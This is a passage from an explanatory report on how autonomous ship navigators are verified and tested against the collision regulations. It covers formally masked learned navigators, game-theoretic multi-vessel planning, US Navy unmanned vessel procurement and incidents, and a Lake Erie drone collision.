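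The safe network, which uses the mask, reached its goal slightly less often than the rule-reward network and took about 100 seconds longer. When the researchers added the mask after training, success in the constructed encounters fell by almost half, probably because the mask led the networks into situations they had rarely encountered in training. A developer who wants a guarantee should therefore train with the mask from the start.

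### What the proof covers

The proof guarantees that there are no violations, but the absence of collisions is only an observed result. The formal emergency rule only requires own ship to carry out the programmed manoeuvre until the emergency is over, so a ship that does this complies by definition, even if it is hit.

The proof also does not establish that a permitted action always exists. If the verifier finds no acceptable give-way manoeuvre within the 200 seconds, it returns an empty list. The hand-tuned thresholds are meant to prevent this, but Krasowski and Althoff leave it to future work to prove that the thresholds work.

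The proof also rests on five assumptions:

- The ships are on the open sea, with no land, fixed obstacles or traffic separation zones.
- There are exactly two vessels, both power-driven.
- Own ship moves exactly as its mathematical model predicts.
- Own ship measures the target's position, course and speed without error.
- No encounter is already under way at the start.

Most real voyages break at least one of these assumptions. In the model, own ship can change its rate of turn instantly and always moves in the direction it is pointing, whereas a real hull takes time to start turning and drifts sideways. The emergency prediction also depends on real targets staying within its assumed limits, and a ferry doing 25 knots would exceed the assumed maximum of 19. An error of a few degrees in the target's course could put own ship in the wrong state, and the mask would then enforce the wrong duty.

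The guarantee also depends on how well the formulas express the regulations. If an encounter fell in the gap between their definitions of head-on and crossing, a ship could make any manoeuvre and still be provably compliant until the emergency rule applied.

Dietrich and colleagues replace the assumed limits on the target's movement with measured ones. They ran a model vessel across their pool about 100 times, measured the disturbances acting on it, and added these to a simulator. They then used 1,500 simulated tracks to draw the region the vessel could reach, and another 1,500 to check it. The vessel should stay inside the region on at least 95 per cent of tracks. This guarantee is weaker than one covering "every position", but it is based on evidence about the actual vessel. It holds only while conditions resemble those in the measurements. The disturbance was outside the expected range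 in two of 60 later trials with waves. The predictions also reached only 2.5 seconds ahead, and the method still handles just two vessels.

### Learned navigators without a guarantee

Most learned navigators have no verifier. Waltz and Okhrin trained a network to steer a simulated 320-metre tanker and included the COLREGs in its reward. The network can handle any number of target ships and also uses earlier observations, which helps when AIS messages are late or noisy. They tested it on a set of single-ship encounters called "Around the Clock", on 18 multi-ship problems from Imazu's set, and on two problems in which several ships ran the same network. They report that it reached its destination, avoided collisions and obeyed the traffic rules in every case. This is good evidence about those cases, all in calm water, but it does not rule out failures in others. In the multi-ship problems,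 whether the network obeyed the rules may also depend on which duty the judge puts first.

Müller and colleagues repeat their search for failures throughout training. They add the encounters it finds to a fixed-size training pool, replacing the oldest ones. They report that this makes compliance more consistent. But even if the search stops finding violations, some may still exist.

Recent papers also apply language models to ship navigation. *Navigation-GPT* (2025) presents a framework for doing so. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) uses vision-language models, which process images and text together, to detect hazards and choose safety manoeuvres. *WaterVideoQA* (2026) uses agents that combine several kinds of input to reason about a vessel's surroundings and how the rules apply. Such models might help where geometry is not enough, such as in interpreting two black balls on a mast.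 However, a model can explain Rule 15 correctly and still turn the ship too late, so testers have to score the ship's track as well as the model's answers.

*RiverVLN* (2026) limits the language model to interpreting long instructions that mention objects, directions and stopping conditions, and leaves safe execution to a conventional map-based planner beneath it. Any guarantee would have to come from the planner, which testers can examine without the language model. A mask could also sit beneath the language model, since it checks an action regardless of what proposed it. Krasowski and Althoff's results suggest that the vessel might have trouble reaching its destination if the language model was trained without the mask.

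### The third ship

The two-vessel assumption is the hardest to remove, because with a third ship the rules can contradict each other. Suppose own ship steers north at 12 knots. An overtaking ship 2 miles astern also steers north, at 18 knots. A crossing ship 4 miles east and 4 miles north of own ship steers west at 12 knots. If none of them changes course or speed, all three will reach the same point in 20 minutes.

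Under Rule 13 the overtaking ship must keep clear, so Rule 17 requires own ship to hold its course and speed (stand on). Under Rule 15 own ship must give way to the crossing ship, usually by turning to starboard. In Krasowski and Althoff's version, standing on means turning less than 10 degrees and giving way means turning at least 20. The table assumes that own ship turns at once and the other two hold their courses.

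| Own ship's turn to starboard | CPA with crossing ship (miles) | CPA with overtaking ship (miles) | Shortfall in giving way | Excess in standing on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 | 20° | 0° |
| 5° | 0.25 | 0.34 | 15° | 0° |
| 15° | 0.74 | 0.87 | 5° | 5° |
| 20° | 0.98 | 1.04 | 0° | 10° |
| 30° | 1.46 | 1.24 | 0° | 20° |

No angle gives zero in both of the last two columns, because no turn can be both under 10 degrees and at least 20. A 15-degree turn breaks both duties. Giving way by slowing down instead would break the stand-on duty, which requires a vessel to keep its speed as well as its course. At 6 knots, the overtaking ship would also reach own ship in 10 minutes instead of 20.

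The larger turns take own ship further from both of the others, but they can be dangerous if the overtaking ship turns at the same time. The duty to stand on exists to prevent this. Suppose the overtaking ship turns 20 degrees to starboard to pass on that side, expecting own ship to hold its course. If own ship does so, the CPA is 1.6 miles. If own ship turns 30 degrees to starboard at the same moment, the CPA falls to about 90 metres.

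### Ranking some duties and not others

Lercher and colleagues handle the conflict with their ranking of legal concerns, which puts avoiding a collision above the encounter rules but doesn't rank giving way and standing on against each other. Such a ranking is called a *partial order* because it can leave some pairs unranked.

The ranking also determines how to compare two actions. One action is at least as good as another if, for every concern on which it does worse, there is a more important concern on which it does better. The turns in the table can serve as a small example, with each breach measured in degrees:

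- Turning 30 degrees beats holding course. It does worse on standing on, but it avoids a collision, which matters more.
- Turning 20 degrees beats turning 30. Both avoid a collision and give way fully, but 20 degrees is a smaller breach of the duty to stand on.
- Turns of 5, 15 and 20 degrees are incomparable. Each does better than the others on one duty and worse on the other, and the two duties have no ranking.

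A planner could therefore choose any of those three turns. This is faithful to the treaty but too permissive, because the 5-degree turn passes only a quarter of a mile from the crossing ship. If a regulator ranked giving way above standing on, only the 20-degree turn would remain. Lercher and colleagues note that many existing systems already use this priority, although the COLREGs do not state it.

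A designer could instead use a weighted sum of the breaches. That always produces an answer, but a small change in one weight can change the ship's behaviour in ways that are hard to predict.

### A game among the vessels

The best action for each vessel depends on what the others do, so Lercher and colleagues treat the encounter as a game in which each vessel picks a complete track from a list. The chosen tracks form a *Nash equilibrium* if no vessel could get an outcome it ranks higher by changing only its own track. Each vessel ranks its private aims, such as a short route, below all its legal duties.

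A game can have many equilibria. In an encounter called the triangle, each of three ships must give way to one of the others and stand on for the third. In this encounter, 102 combinations of tracks were legal equilibria, and 17 remained after taking the ships' private aims into account. A public score then selects one of these, comparing collisions first and the total breach of the encounter rules second.

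The vessels also need a way to agree without revealing their private aims. In one protocol, each vessel broadcasts every equilibrium it finds acceptable, and they keep only those that all of them proposed. In another, the vessels pass a single plan around, and each replaces its own track with a better one until none can improve its own track further. For the triangle, broadcasting took 159 messages and passing a plan around took about 11. But passing a plan around does not always find the best one. In one four-ship encounter, the vessels had not found the best plan after 20 attempts from different starting points.

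The researchers tested the method on seven simulated encounters.

| Encounter | Vessels | Duties broken in the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 2 | 0 |
| Crossing, with one vessel fishing | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 3 |
| Triangle, with one vessel fishing | 3 | 1 |
| Crossing and overtaking | 3 | 2 |
| Four vessels, one fishing and one sailing | 4 | 5 |
| "Gauntlet" | 4 | 2 |

None of the chosen plans led to a collision. In the triangle, all three ships turned to starboard, so each gave way properly but broke its duty to stand on. In the crossing and overtaking encounter, which has the same conflict as the worked example, the plan met every give-way duty but broke two stand-on duties.

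Each broken duty comes with a certificate. A breach is *unsatisfiable* if none of the vessel's available tracks would satisfy the rule. It is *forced* if such a track exists, but the vessel could not reduce the breach without doing worse on another duty that either outranks the broken one or has no ranking relative to it. All 13 breaches were forced.

This result is weaker than it sounds because it follows from the definition of an equilibrium. If a vessel could take another track that reduced a breach at the expense of only less important duties, that track would rank higher and the original plan would not be an equilibrium. An unexplained breach in the seven encounters could therefore only have come from a software error. The certificates are still useful because they show an investigator which duty each breach protected.

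The certificates also depend on the list of tracks. Each ship in the triangle had 41 tracks, only two of which would have satisfied its duty to stand on. One ship in the crossing and overtaking encounter had only four. Lercher and colleagues acknowledge that a breach certified as unsatisfiable might become avoidable with a longer list. The certificates cover changes by only one vessel at a time, so two ships might still have avoided a breach by changing their tracks together.

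### What remains a modelling choice

The partial order makes the legal priorities explicit, but the designers still had to decide several things that the COLREGs don't specify. The encounter rules and their thresholds come from Krasowski and Althoff's formulas. The collision measure is zero unless two ships come within a set radius, so passing just outside it adds no penalty for the most important concern. The public score divides each breach by a typical breach of the same kind, then gives every vessel's breaches equal weight.

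For encounters with fishing or sailing vessels, the researchers also extended Rule 18, using its vessel classes to decide which ship has priority when several meet. In the triangle with a fishing vessel, this cut the number of legal equilibria from 92 to 50. In all 42 that it removed, a power-driven vessel had failed to give way to the fishing vessel. The extension is sensible, but it is not in the treaty, and regulators as much as engineers should decide who makes such choices.

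Computing time also limits the method. The researchers checked every combination of tracks, and the largest encounter had 164,934. If each ship has 41 tracks, three ships have about 69,000 combinations and five have about 116 million, so a busy strait would need a much faster way to find equilibria.

### When other ships do not play along

Lercher and colleagues also simulated *defectors*, vessels that ignore the legal ranking. In four runs, one ship headed straight for its destination at full speed while the others responded legally. An auditor who has the public rules and all the ships' tracks can check whether that ship's track was a legal best response to the others, without knowing its private aims.

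The test identified the defector in three of the four runs, although the paper's abstract refers to all tested cases. In the fourth run, the defector had to stand on for both of the other ships, so it followed the rules by going straight. Missing it was arguably not a failure of the test, but the result shows that a selfish ship can sometimes push the others towards the outcome it prefers without breaking any rules.

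Identifying a defector helps assign blame, but it does not by itself keep the other ships safe. In the simulations, every vessel commits to a complete track before the encounter begins, and the others respond to the defector's track as if they already knew it. At sea, they would discover the defection only as the ships approached each other. Lercher and colleagues want vessels to replan repeatedly during an encounter and learn from what the others do, but their proof holds only if no vessel assumes another has a priority that it does not have.

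Crewed ships are a more immediate problem. Their officers do not exchange lists of tracks with nearby software, so an autonomous vessel would have to guess what they intend. Krasowski and Althoff's emergency prediction handles a target that ignores the rules, but only one target at a time. With several crewed ships nearby, the regions they could reach in three minutes might together block every escape route.

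## How has the US Navy tested its unmanned vessels?

The US Navy has operated large unmanned surface vessels (USVs) among crewed ships for about ten years. It should therefore know more than almost anyone about how software follows the COLREGs at sea, but it has made little of that knowledge public. Most published figures concern distance, and many come from the companies that built the vessels.

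### Bound by the rules, certified by itself

The COLREGs apply to Navy vessels as they do to any others, crewed or not. If a Navy ship's unusual construction keeps it from fully complying with the rules on lights, shapes and sound signals, US law lets the Secretary of the Navy certify the closest possible arrangement. A submarine, for example, cannot carry masthead lights arranged like a tanker's. The Secretary has no such power over the steering rules, and so cannot exempt a USV from giving way when they require it.

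Few outsiders can check that a Navy unmanned vessel gives way when the rules require it. The MASS Code does not cover naval vessels. UNCLOS also makes warships and other government ships on non-commercial service immune on the high seas from the jurisdiction of every state but their own, so foreign inspectors cannot detain them as they could a merchant ship.

UNCLOS requires a warship to have a commanding officer and a crew under military discipline, and lawyers disagree about whether people ashore can meet this requirement. The answer affects whether a USV may lawfully attack an enemy. It matters much less for collision avoidance, because a USV that is not a warship is still a government ship and still a vessel under the COLREGs.

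Because the Public Vessels Act lets the owner of a damaged ship sue the United States, a court can examine the Navy's conduct after a collision, but that is too late to count as verification.

The Navy sets requirements for a USV's autonomous navigation in each programme's contract. No public Navy directive appears to state how many encounters a USV must handle correctly, or at what distance. The Pentagon's best-known rule on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, governs weapons and excludes unarmed platforms. The Naval Sea Systems Command's *US Navy releases request for proposals for medium unmanned surface vehicle* describes a 2019 request for a vessel "capable of autonomous navigation and mission execution". The Navy's 2026 solicitation is more specific and includes COLREGs compliance among the things to test.

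The Navy writes the requirement, judges the evidence and operates the vessel, whereas a merchant shipowner using the MASS Code has to convince another party that the vessel meets the requirements.

### What the early voyages measured

*Sea Hunter* began as a project of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to build a vessel that could follow a submarine for months without a crew. The contractor, Leidos, first put the vessel's software on a 32-foot workboat. In January 2015 the company reported that the boat had travelled 35 nautical miles along the Mississippi coast using charts and commercial radar, and had avoided land, buoys and other vessels without human direction. Later that year it reported about six weeks of COLREGs trials in which a test boat had to avoid another vessel. Later trials were to include encounters with several vessels and with vessels that behaved adversarially.

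These trials addressed compliance with the collision regulations, and the company's announcements described successes. The announcements did not give the closest distances between vessels, the size and timing of the turns, or the number of failures, so readers cannot apply any of the scoring methods to the trials.

DARPA christened the 40-metre *Sea Hunter* in April 2016. Longer voyages followed, and testers began to measure the share of each passage that a vessel completed in autonomous mode. Ghost Fleet Overlord, a Pentagon programme that converted commercial support vessels, used this measure for two passages from the Gulf Coast to California.

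| Voyage | Reported result | People aboard | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sea Hunter*, San Diego to Hawaii and back (announced 2019) | Completed autonomously | None, except for short visits from an escort vessel to check machinery | Leidos |
| *Ranger*, Gulf Coast to California (2020) | About 4,700 nautical miles, 97 per cent in autonomous mode | A small crew | Defense Department |
| *Nomad*, Gulf Coast to California (2021) | 4,421 nautical miles, 98 per cent in autonomous mode | A small crew | Defense Department |

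The percentages are impressive evidence of endurance, but poor evidence that the vessels follow the collision regulations, because a ship in mid-ocean can go for days without having to give way and people are most likely to take over where navigation is hardest. For example, crews steered the two Overlord vessels through the Panama Canal.

If the shares refer to distance, *Nomad* covered about 88 miles outside autonomous mode, including about 44 in the canal. If the crew had also taken over for half an hour at 12 knots whenever an encounter looked dangerous, each takeover would have covered 6 miles. They could have done this seven times, and *Nomad* would still have completed 98 per cent of its passage autonomously. Nothing suggests that this happened, but ruling it out would require a count of encounters and takeovers rather than a percentage.

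*Sea Hunter*'s voyage to Hawaii is stronger evidence in one respect, because nobody was on board to correct a bad turn. But it had an escort, and other ships may have kept farther away from two vessels than they would have from one.

DARPA's *Defiant*, christened in August 2025, has none of the things a crew would need, which allowed its designers to simplify the hull. The main purpose of the demonstration was to show that such a ship could stay at sea reliably without anyone to repair it. Reliability matters to the COLREGs, since a ship that loses its rudder cannot give way, but a ship could run for a year without a breakdown and still turn the wrong way, to port, in every head-on encounter. *Defiant* also has no bridge where an officer could stand by during a risky test, so testers have to rely on a remote override or arrange the encounter so that the target ship can always escape.

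In April 2022, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended that the Navy establish criteria for evaluating its uncrewed prototypes. Without criteria set in advance, the Navy can count almost any completed voyage as a success. Congress had already set a criterion for machinery in its defence act for fiscal 2021, which required a 30-day demonstration of the engines and electrical systems before the medium and large USV programmes could move into full development.

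Fabey's *US Navy intends to release a MUSV request for prototype proposal* quotes a July 2026 GAO report, which says the Navy found that its medium USV prototypes "demonstrated more capability" than expected and suited more missions. This finding reflects the judgement of Navy and fleet officials, not an independent measurement of how the prototypes behaved in traffic.

### *Seahawk* joins the fleet

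*Seahawk*, a sister ship of *Sea Hunter*, moved from experiment to regular service on 14 April 2026, according to a Leidos post reproduced in SOFX's *US Navy Names Seven Contractors for At-Sea MUSV Prototype Testing* (2026). In September, a Leidos press release published in Seapower Magazine as *Leidos autonomy earns its place at RIMPAC and with carrier strike group* (2026) announced that *Seahawk* was operating with the aircraft carrier *Theodore Roosevelt* and its escorts, and that *Sea Hunter* had taken part in RIMPAC, a large multinational exercise. The Navy confirmed the deployment in October, according to The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* (2026). Naval Today's *US Navy deploys USV with Carrier Strike Group for first time* (2026) also describes it as the first deployment of an unmanned vessel with a carrier strike group.

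The Navy evidently trusts *Seahawk* enough to sail it near a carrier. But neither the Navy nor Leidos appears to have published how much of the voyage the software steered, how often a person intervened, or how the vessel handled other traffic.

A strike group is also an unusual place to follow the COLREGs. Ships in formation hold station for hours at distances that might set off a collision alarm. A carrier launching or recovering aircraft counts as restricted in its ability to manoeuvre, so *Seahawk* normally has to keep clear of it, unless the carrier is overtaking. The carrier may also turn into the wind with little warning to vessels outside the formation. If *Seahawk* receives the formation's orders by radio, its software can anticipate the turn, but it has no such information about a fishing boat's movements. Months of good station-keeping are therefore little evidence of how *Seahawk*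 would handle encounters with vessels outside the group.

### The 2026 competition

The Navy is now buying medium USVs in quantity. It had about four in early 2026 and projects more than 30 in the Indo-Pacific by 2030, according to Captain Garrett Miller, cited by SOFX. It held a competition, which it calls a marketplace, to choose the builders. The Navy planned to test vessels that companies had developed largely at their own expense, instead of paying for a design to its detailed specification.

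The Navy opened the Medium USV competition on 26 March and closed it on 17 April, which gave companies only three weeks to write their proposals. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Picks Seven Contenders for Medium USV Program* (2026) reports that companies submitted more than two dozen designs and had to be able to complete a demonstration by October. Shephard Media's *US Navy to acquire and test uncrewed surface vessel prototypes* adds that the Navy wanted "technically mature solutions" and would accept converted vessels as well as new ones.

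On 29 May the U.S. Navy (2026) named seven companies for trials at sea: Birdon, Galliano Marine Services, Huntington Ingalls Industries (HII), Leidos, PacMar Technologies, Saronic Technologies and Sea Machines. Each company whose vessel successfully completed the test would receive 15 million dollars and could compete for production orders. (Naval News' *U.S. Navy Selects 7 Contenders for the MUSV Program* describes the money as support for the testing itself, but the Navy's own announcement makes it conditional on success.)

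Naval News also lists the common requirements. *Prototype Warfare* (2026), Josh Richards's commentary in The Maritime Executive, gives the same figures and explains the sea state.

| Requirement | Public standard |
|---|---|
| Range | 2,500 nautical miles |
| Speed | 25 knots |
| Sea conditions | Sea state 4, with waves up to roughly 8 feet (2.4 metres) |
| Payload | Up to 25 tonnes |
| Autonomy | At least some form of autonomous operation |
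| COLREGs compliance | Named as a subject of testing, with no public figure |

The last row is based on Govly, a site that summarises government contract notices. Its summary of the solicitation lists tests of "perception, situation awareness, COLREGS compliance, and long-duration missions", but how the Navy judged compliance is much less clear.

### Who wrote the test?

The companies did much of the testing. Bid Banana's *Medium Unmanned Surface Vessel (MUSV) Family of Systems (FoS) program* (2026), another summary of the notice, says that each proposal had to include a plan for completing an "on-water MUSV Test Event". Govly lists planning, running and reporting on the test among the services the Navy was buying, along with the labour, vessels and facilities. It also lists the test report as an item to deliver.

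This resembles the MASS Code, under which the applicant also drafts the test plan. Both approaches draw on the company's knowledge of where its system is likely to fail, but the company has a strong incentive not to test those situations. The Navy could correct for this by adding encounters that it keeps secret until the day of the test, and it could also have observers record each run. Whether it did either is not public.

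The Navy's research office paid for the scoring method that Heistand and Payne developed. They also proposed comparing software with graded ship handlers from the Surface Warfare School, which was meant to inform this kind of decision. There is no public evidence that the competition used the scoring method or the comparison.

To compare seven vessels fairly, the vessels would also have to face the same encounters. If one company planned ten head-on meetings in daylight and another planned ten crossings at night, their success rates would not be comparable.

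The long-distance requirement could not have provided the missing encounters. Covering 2,500 miles at 25 knots takes 100 hours, and the cargo ship *Weser Stahl* had about 120 encounters in a year, or between one and two every 100 hours. If a vessel handled two encounters without a fault, its failure rate could still be as high as 78 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Staged encounters are far more efficient. Ten each of four types (head-on, overtaking, and crossing from either side) would take about 20 hours at half an hour each, and if the vessel handled them all without a fault, the upper bound on its failure rate would fall to 7 per cent. That is still weak evidence, but the tests would fit easily into a summer of trials.

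### Speed, waves and substitute vessels

The required speed makes collision avoidance harder. Suppose a USV heading north is on a collision course with a ship heading west at 12 knots. If the USV also makes 12 knots, the two close at 17 knots, and the last 6 miles between them take 21 minutes. If the USV makes 25 knots, they close at 28 knots, and the same distance takes 13 minutes. The USV will also be faster than most merchant ships going its way, so it will often be the overtaking vessel and have to keep clear until it is well past. A company that tested compliance at 10 knots would therefore have tested an easier task than the one the Navy requires.

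Waves also make detection harder. In sea state 4, radar picks up echoes from the water that can hide a small boat, and cameras pitch and roll. Heistand and Payne chose calm days for their sea tests, but a buyer who requires a vessel to make 25 knots in 8-foot waves needs to know whether it can detect a fishing boat in those conditions.

Some of the tests may not have used the vessel that the Navy will receive. Defense News reports that the chosen companies were to prepare for an on-water test "with a surrogate vessel". A surrogate can carry the same software, but it turns and stops differently, and its sensors may be at a different height. The distance to the visible horizon in nautical miles is about 2.1 times the square root of the camera's height in metres, so the horizon is just over 4 miles away for a camera 4 metres above the water and more than 8 miles away for one at 16 metres. A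 company could fairly reuse test results on which way the software chooses to turn, but it would have to measure again how early the new vessel detects a small boat and how long the turn takes.

### Thirty orders and a lawsuit

On 29 September the Navy announced contracts for 30 vessels, ten each from Galliano, HII and Saronic, at an average price of 40 million dollars per vessel. The first deliveries are due before the end of September 2027. *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M per vessel* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the three winners had completed "phase one" of the at-sea testing, and that the four losing companies had also completed at-sea testing.

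All seven vessels therefore completed the compliance test. Perhaps they all complied well with the COLREGs, and the Navy chose among them on price, payload and manufacturing, or perhaps the test was easy to complete. An outsider could tell which from the scores, or even from a description of the encounters. "Completed" is also weaker than "passed", since a vessel can complete a test and do badly in it.

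Accounts of the timetable differ. In late November, Richards expected the demonstrations to end in December, two months after the awards. Later phases of testing could explain the difference, but that would mean the Navy ordered 30 vessels before the trials ended.

Saildrone and Blue Water Autonomy, two companies the Navy had excluded before the sea trials, sued in July. Defense News reports that Saildrone's complaint cited more than 2.5 million nautical miles of operation since 2012 and a fleet of more than 70 vessels. This is far more experience at sea than any single trial could provide. But like the Overlord percentages, the mileage is incomplete evidence of compliance because it does not include how many encounters the vessels had or what they did in them.

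Saildrone won its court challenge to the Navy's evaluation of its proposal. According to The Maritime Executive's *Saildrone Wins Court Challenge to USN’s New Procurement Evaluation Program* (2026), the Navy had originally found the proposal non-compliant on all three evaluation criteria, but dropped two of those findings after the company challenged them. The judge found that the Navy had treated Saildrone differently from its competitors and had acted in an "arbitrary and capricious manner". The court ordered the Navy to re-evaluate the proposal by the criteria it had applied to the others. Until it does, the Navy may commit no more than $1.5 billion of the programme's $2.1 billion to production. The 30 vessels would cost about $1.2 billion at the average price, so the Navy can still order them within that limit.

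The court ruled on whether the procurement was fair and did not assess anyone's collision avoidance. But if officials applied criteria unevenly when they compared written proposals, outsiders have less reason to assume that they judged the sea trials evenly.

Galliano's shipbuilding group works with the defence company Anduril, whose hull design comes from HD Hyundai in South Korea. The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy* (2026) reports that Anduril and HD Hyundai ran a 368-ton former Navy support vessel near Long Beach for about three and a half hours, with the Navy and the classification society ABS taking part. Shore stations monitored the vessel throughout. The companies said that the trial covered autonomous navigation, changes of mission, coordinated operations with several vessels and responses to system failures. Testing failures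 deliberately is good practice, and the published account supports a claim that the system works. However, it gives no results for any encounter, so it does not support a claim that the system follows Rule 15.

### Failures off California

The Navy's best-documented failures involve much smaller boats. In August 2025 Reuters, citing videos and people familiar with the programme, reported that a drone boat had stalled during a Navy test off California the previous month. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second drone boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, went over its deck and landed in the water. Saronic built one of the boats and BlackSea Technologies the other.

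A few weeks earlier, another BlackSea vessel had suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized, and its captain went into the water, was rescued, and declined medical attention. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both incidents resulted from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and the separate autonomy software. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, then paused a contract with L3Harris, which supplied some of that software.

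In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal described a third case. During a Navy exercise off California that May, more than a dozen boats running Anduril's software rejected their instructions and stopped, as they were designed to do after a fault. The stopped boats became a hazard to the other vessels in the exercise, and sailors later warned that people could die if nobody corrected the problem.

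The moving boat in the July collision would be in clear breach of the COLREGs under almost any analysis. A boat that has stalled and cannot manoeuvre is not under command, so the other boat had to keep clear. Even if the stalled boat had only been waiting, a proper lookout should have detected it. Boats this short need not show the signals for a vessel not under command, so those signals would not have helped.

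The larger vessels carry better sensors and different software, and they have more time to react, so it would be wrong to conclude that they behave in the same way. Tests are also meant to find faults, and a programme that reported none would be less credible. But two of the faults could easily occur in a larger vessel.

A hull, an engine controller and an autonomy program from different suppliers can each pass their own tests and still fail to work together. The vessel near Long Beach combined a navigation system from HD Hyundai's group with Anduril's software, so its testers need to check each program's output, whether steering commands reach the rudder, and what happens if a command arrives late or twice.

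The second is stopping when something fails. A stationary boat is a serious problem in the middle of a formation, though a small one in empty water. If one fault stops a dozen boats at once, every other vessel nearby has a dozen new obstacles to avoid, a danger that tests with one vessel at a time would not reveal.

### Chasing and hiding

Some naval missions directly conflict with the COLREGs. The Defense Innovation Unit has asked for small USVs that can avoid collisions safely in low visibility, without satellite positioning and after losing contact with their operators (sUAS News, *production ready inexpensive maritime expeditionary prime small unmanned surface vehicle susv*, 2024). It also asked for a sprint speed of at least 35 knots and autonomous interception.

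HII built such a boat, the Watcher, and tested two of them at sea in December 2025. The tests included "government-led autonomy assessments" and trials in degraded conditions, according to MarineLink's *Romulus USV Passes Critical Military Test* (2026). *HII/MetalCraft Marine Autonomous ROMULUS USV with HII Autonomy* (2026), an HII press release published by Seapower Magazine, quotes a memorandum in which the Defense Innovation Unit concluded that the boat could loiter in an assigned area before "sprinting to interdict a noncooperative, maneuvering vessel". The unit added that HII had met the prototype's key technical goals. A customer's endorsement carries more weight than HII's own claims, but the metrics behind it are unpublished.

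An interceptor deliberately puts itself on a collision course. Its software has to treat one vessel as a target to approach and every other vessel as traffic to avoid, even when their radar tracks cross or merge. The software could pass separate tests of interception in empty water and of collision avoidance, but still fail when it has to do both at once. Testers should therefore run an interception with a ferry and a few fishing boats in the way, and check what the interceptor does when the ferry passes between it and its target.

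Avoiding detection creates a different problem, because a naval vessel's lights, AIS broadcasts and radar can all reveal it. The rules on AIS exempt warships, but the COLREGs require lights from sunset to sunrise and make no general exception for vessels avoiding detection. The COLREGs also require a ship with working radar to use it properly.

A USV has less warning of a collision with its radar off. Suppose that in the same crossing, with the USV at 25 knots, its radar would detect the merchant ship at 8 miles and its cameras at 2. It would have 17 minutes before the collision with radar but only a little over four with cameras alone, which is less than the five minutes at which Pedersen and colleagues would require even a stand-on vessel to act. If it slowed to 8 knots and was still on a collision course, the cameras would give it about eight minutes. A USV operating with its radar off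 may therefore have to run slowly, which Rule 6 on safe speed also supports.

Turning off a USV's lights can leave the other ship unable to follow the rules. Suppose a dark USV approaches a merchant ship from the merchant ship's starboard side. If the USV's cameras count as observing visually and can see the merchant ship's lights, the two are legally in sight of one another and the crossing rule applies to both. The merchant ship must then give way to a vessel that its officers cannot see. If the USV follows Rule 17 by holding its course and waiting for the merchant ship to act, it will be heading for a collision.

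The practical solution is for a dark vessel to stay far enough from other ships that no risk of collision arises, because the duties to give way and stand on begin only with that risk. Keeping this distance does not make it lawful to switch off the lights, but testers can check for it by running encounters in which the target never reacts and requiring a much larger CPA than usual. The Navy made a similar choice with crewed ships after two of its destroyers collided with merchant ships in 2017, killing 17 sailors. It told crews to broadcast AIS in busy waters, accepting that others could track them.

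An opponent can also exploit a USV's predictability. If the opponent knows that the USV always gives way to vessels on its starboard side, it can repeatedly steer a fishing boat across the USV's bow and push it off its route. Rule 2 permits departures from the rules to avoid immediate danger, but it does not cover harassment that stops short of that. A commander could order a person to take over if the radio link works. Otherwise the USV will be delayed unless it has software that can distinguish harassment from ordinary traffic, and errors in that software would be dangerous.

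### What secrecy prevents outsiders from checking

These tactics give the Navy a legitimate reason to keep some details secret. Anyone who knew the distance at which a USV starts to turn, or how far its cameras can see without radar, could exploit that information. But the Navy could publish the number of encounters of each type, the number of takeovers and the share of runs that met its standard without revealing a sensor range or a threshold. It already publishes similar totals for distance.

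Secrecy also covers procurement. Both July complaints were heavily redacted, Defense News reports, and the Navy declined to comment on pending litigation. Outsiders therefore could not tell what the Navy had found lacking in the two proposals, or whether the disputed points involved autonomy, the test plan or a factory.

The remaining checks are limited. GAO reports to Congress and can see restricted information, but it mostly examines cost, schedule and management. The office of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is independent of the armed services, but in May 2025 the Defense Secretary cut it to 46 staff, about half its previous size. The National Transportation Safety Board can investigate when a Navy vessel hits a merchant ship, but its duty to investigate major casualties at sea does not cover those involving only public vessels.

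Classification is another option, because ABS's new requirements for USVs also cover smaller government vessels. An ABS surveyor with the right clearance could watch the Navy's encounters, score them against an agreed standard and certify the result without publishing the thresholds. Merchant crews would still have to take the details on trust, but they would no longer have to rely on the vessel's owner alone.

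## What have accidents and civilian trials at sea shown?

Civilian operators have less reason than the Navy to keep their results secret, and accident investigators publish their findings. The fullest public account of a collision between an uncrewed vessel and a crewed one describes a boat hitting a small research drone on Lake Erie. The drone did not manoeuvre to avoid the boat, and the boat's operator never saw the drone.

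### The Lake Erie collision

On the evening of 10 August 2024, a NOAA laboratory was using a drone to collect water samples about five nautical miles off Monroe, Michigan, where larger pleasure boats regularly pass. The drone, a SeaTrac SP-48, was 15.7 feet (4.8 metres) long and shaped like a surfboard. *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026) explains that it was in "adapted hold" mode, in which it returned to preset positions whenever it drifted more than 150 feet away. A remote pilot monitored it from shore. Its software could hold a position but not assess traffic, so the uncrewed drone could not avoid collisions autonomously.

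The drone's pilot was working from home, and its navigation cameras and video recording were off, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* (2026). At about 19:12 a 45-foot motor yacht ran into the drone at about 20 knots. The yacht heeled over and threw its operator to the deck, causing minor injuries. The drone broke up under the hull and jammed in the starboard propeller pod. The drone, worth about $186,000, was a total loss, and the yacht had about $100,000 in damage.

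The yacht's operator had six decades of boating experience. Swanson (2026), in *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults 'Uncrewed Vessel' Watchstanding*, reports that the boat had no AIS, that its radar mast was folded down, and that the operator was not monitoring the radio or a chart plotter. The Maritime Executive calls this fully compliant for a boat of that size. That is fair as a statement about what the boat had to carry, but Rule 7 also requires proper use of any radar that is fitted and working, so the folded mast is open to argument. (US inland rules apply on the American side of the Great Lakes, but their requirements on lookout and radar are essentially the same as those in the COLREGs.)

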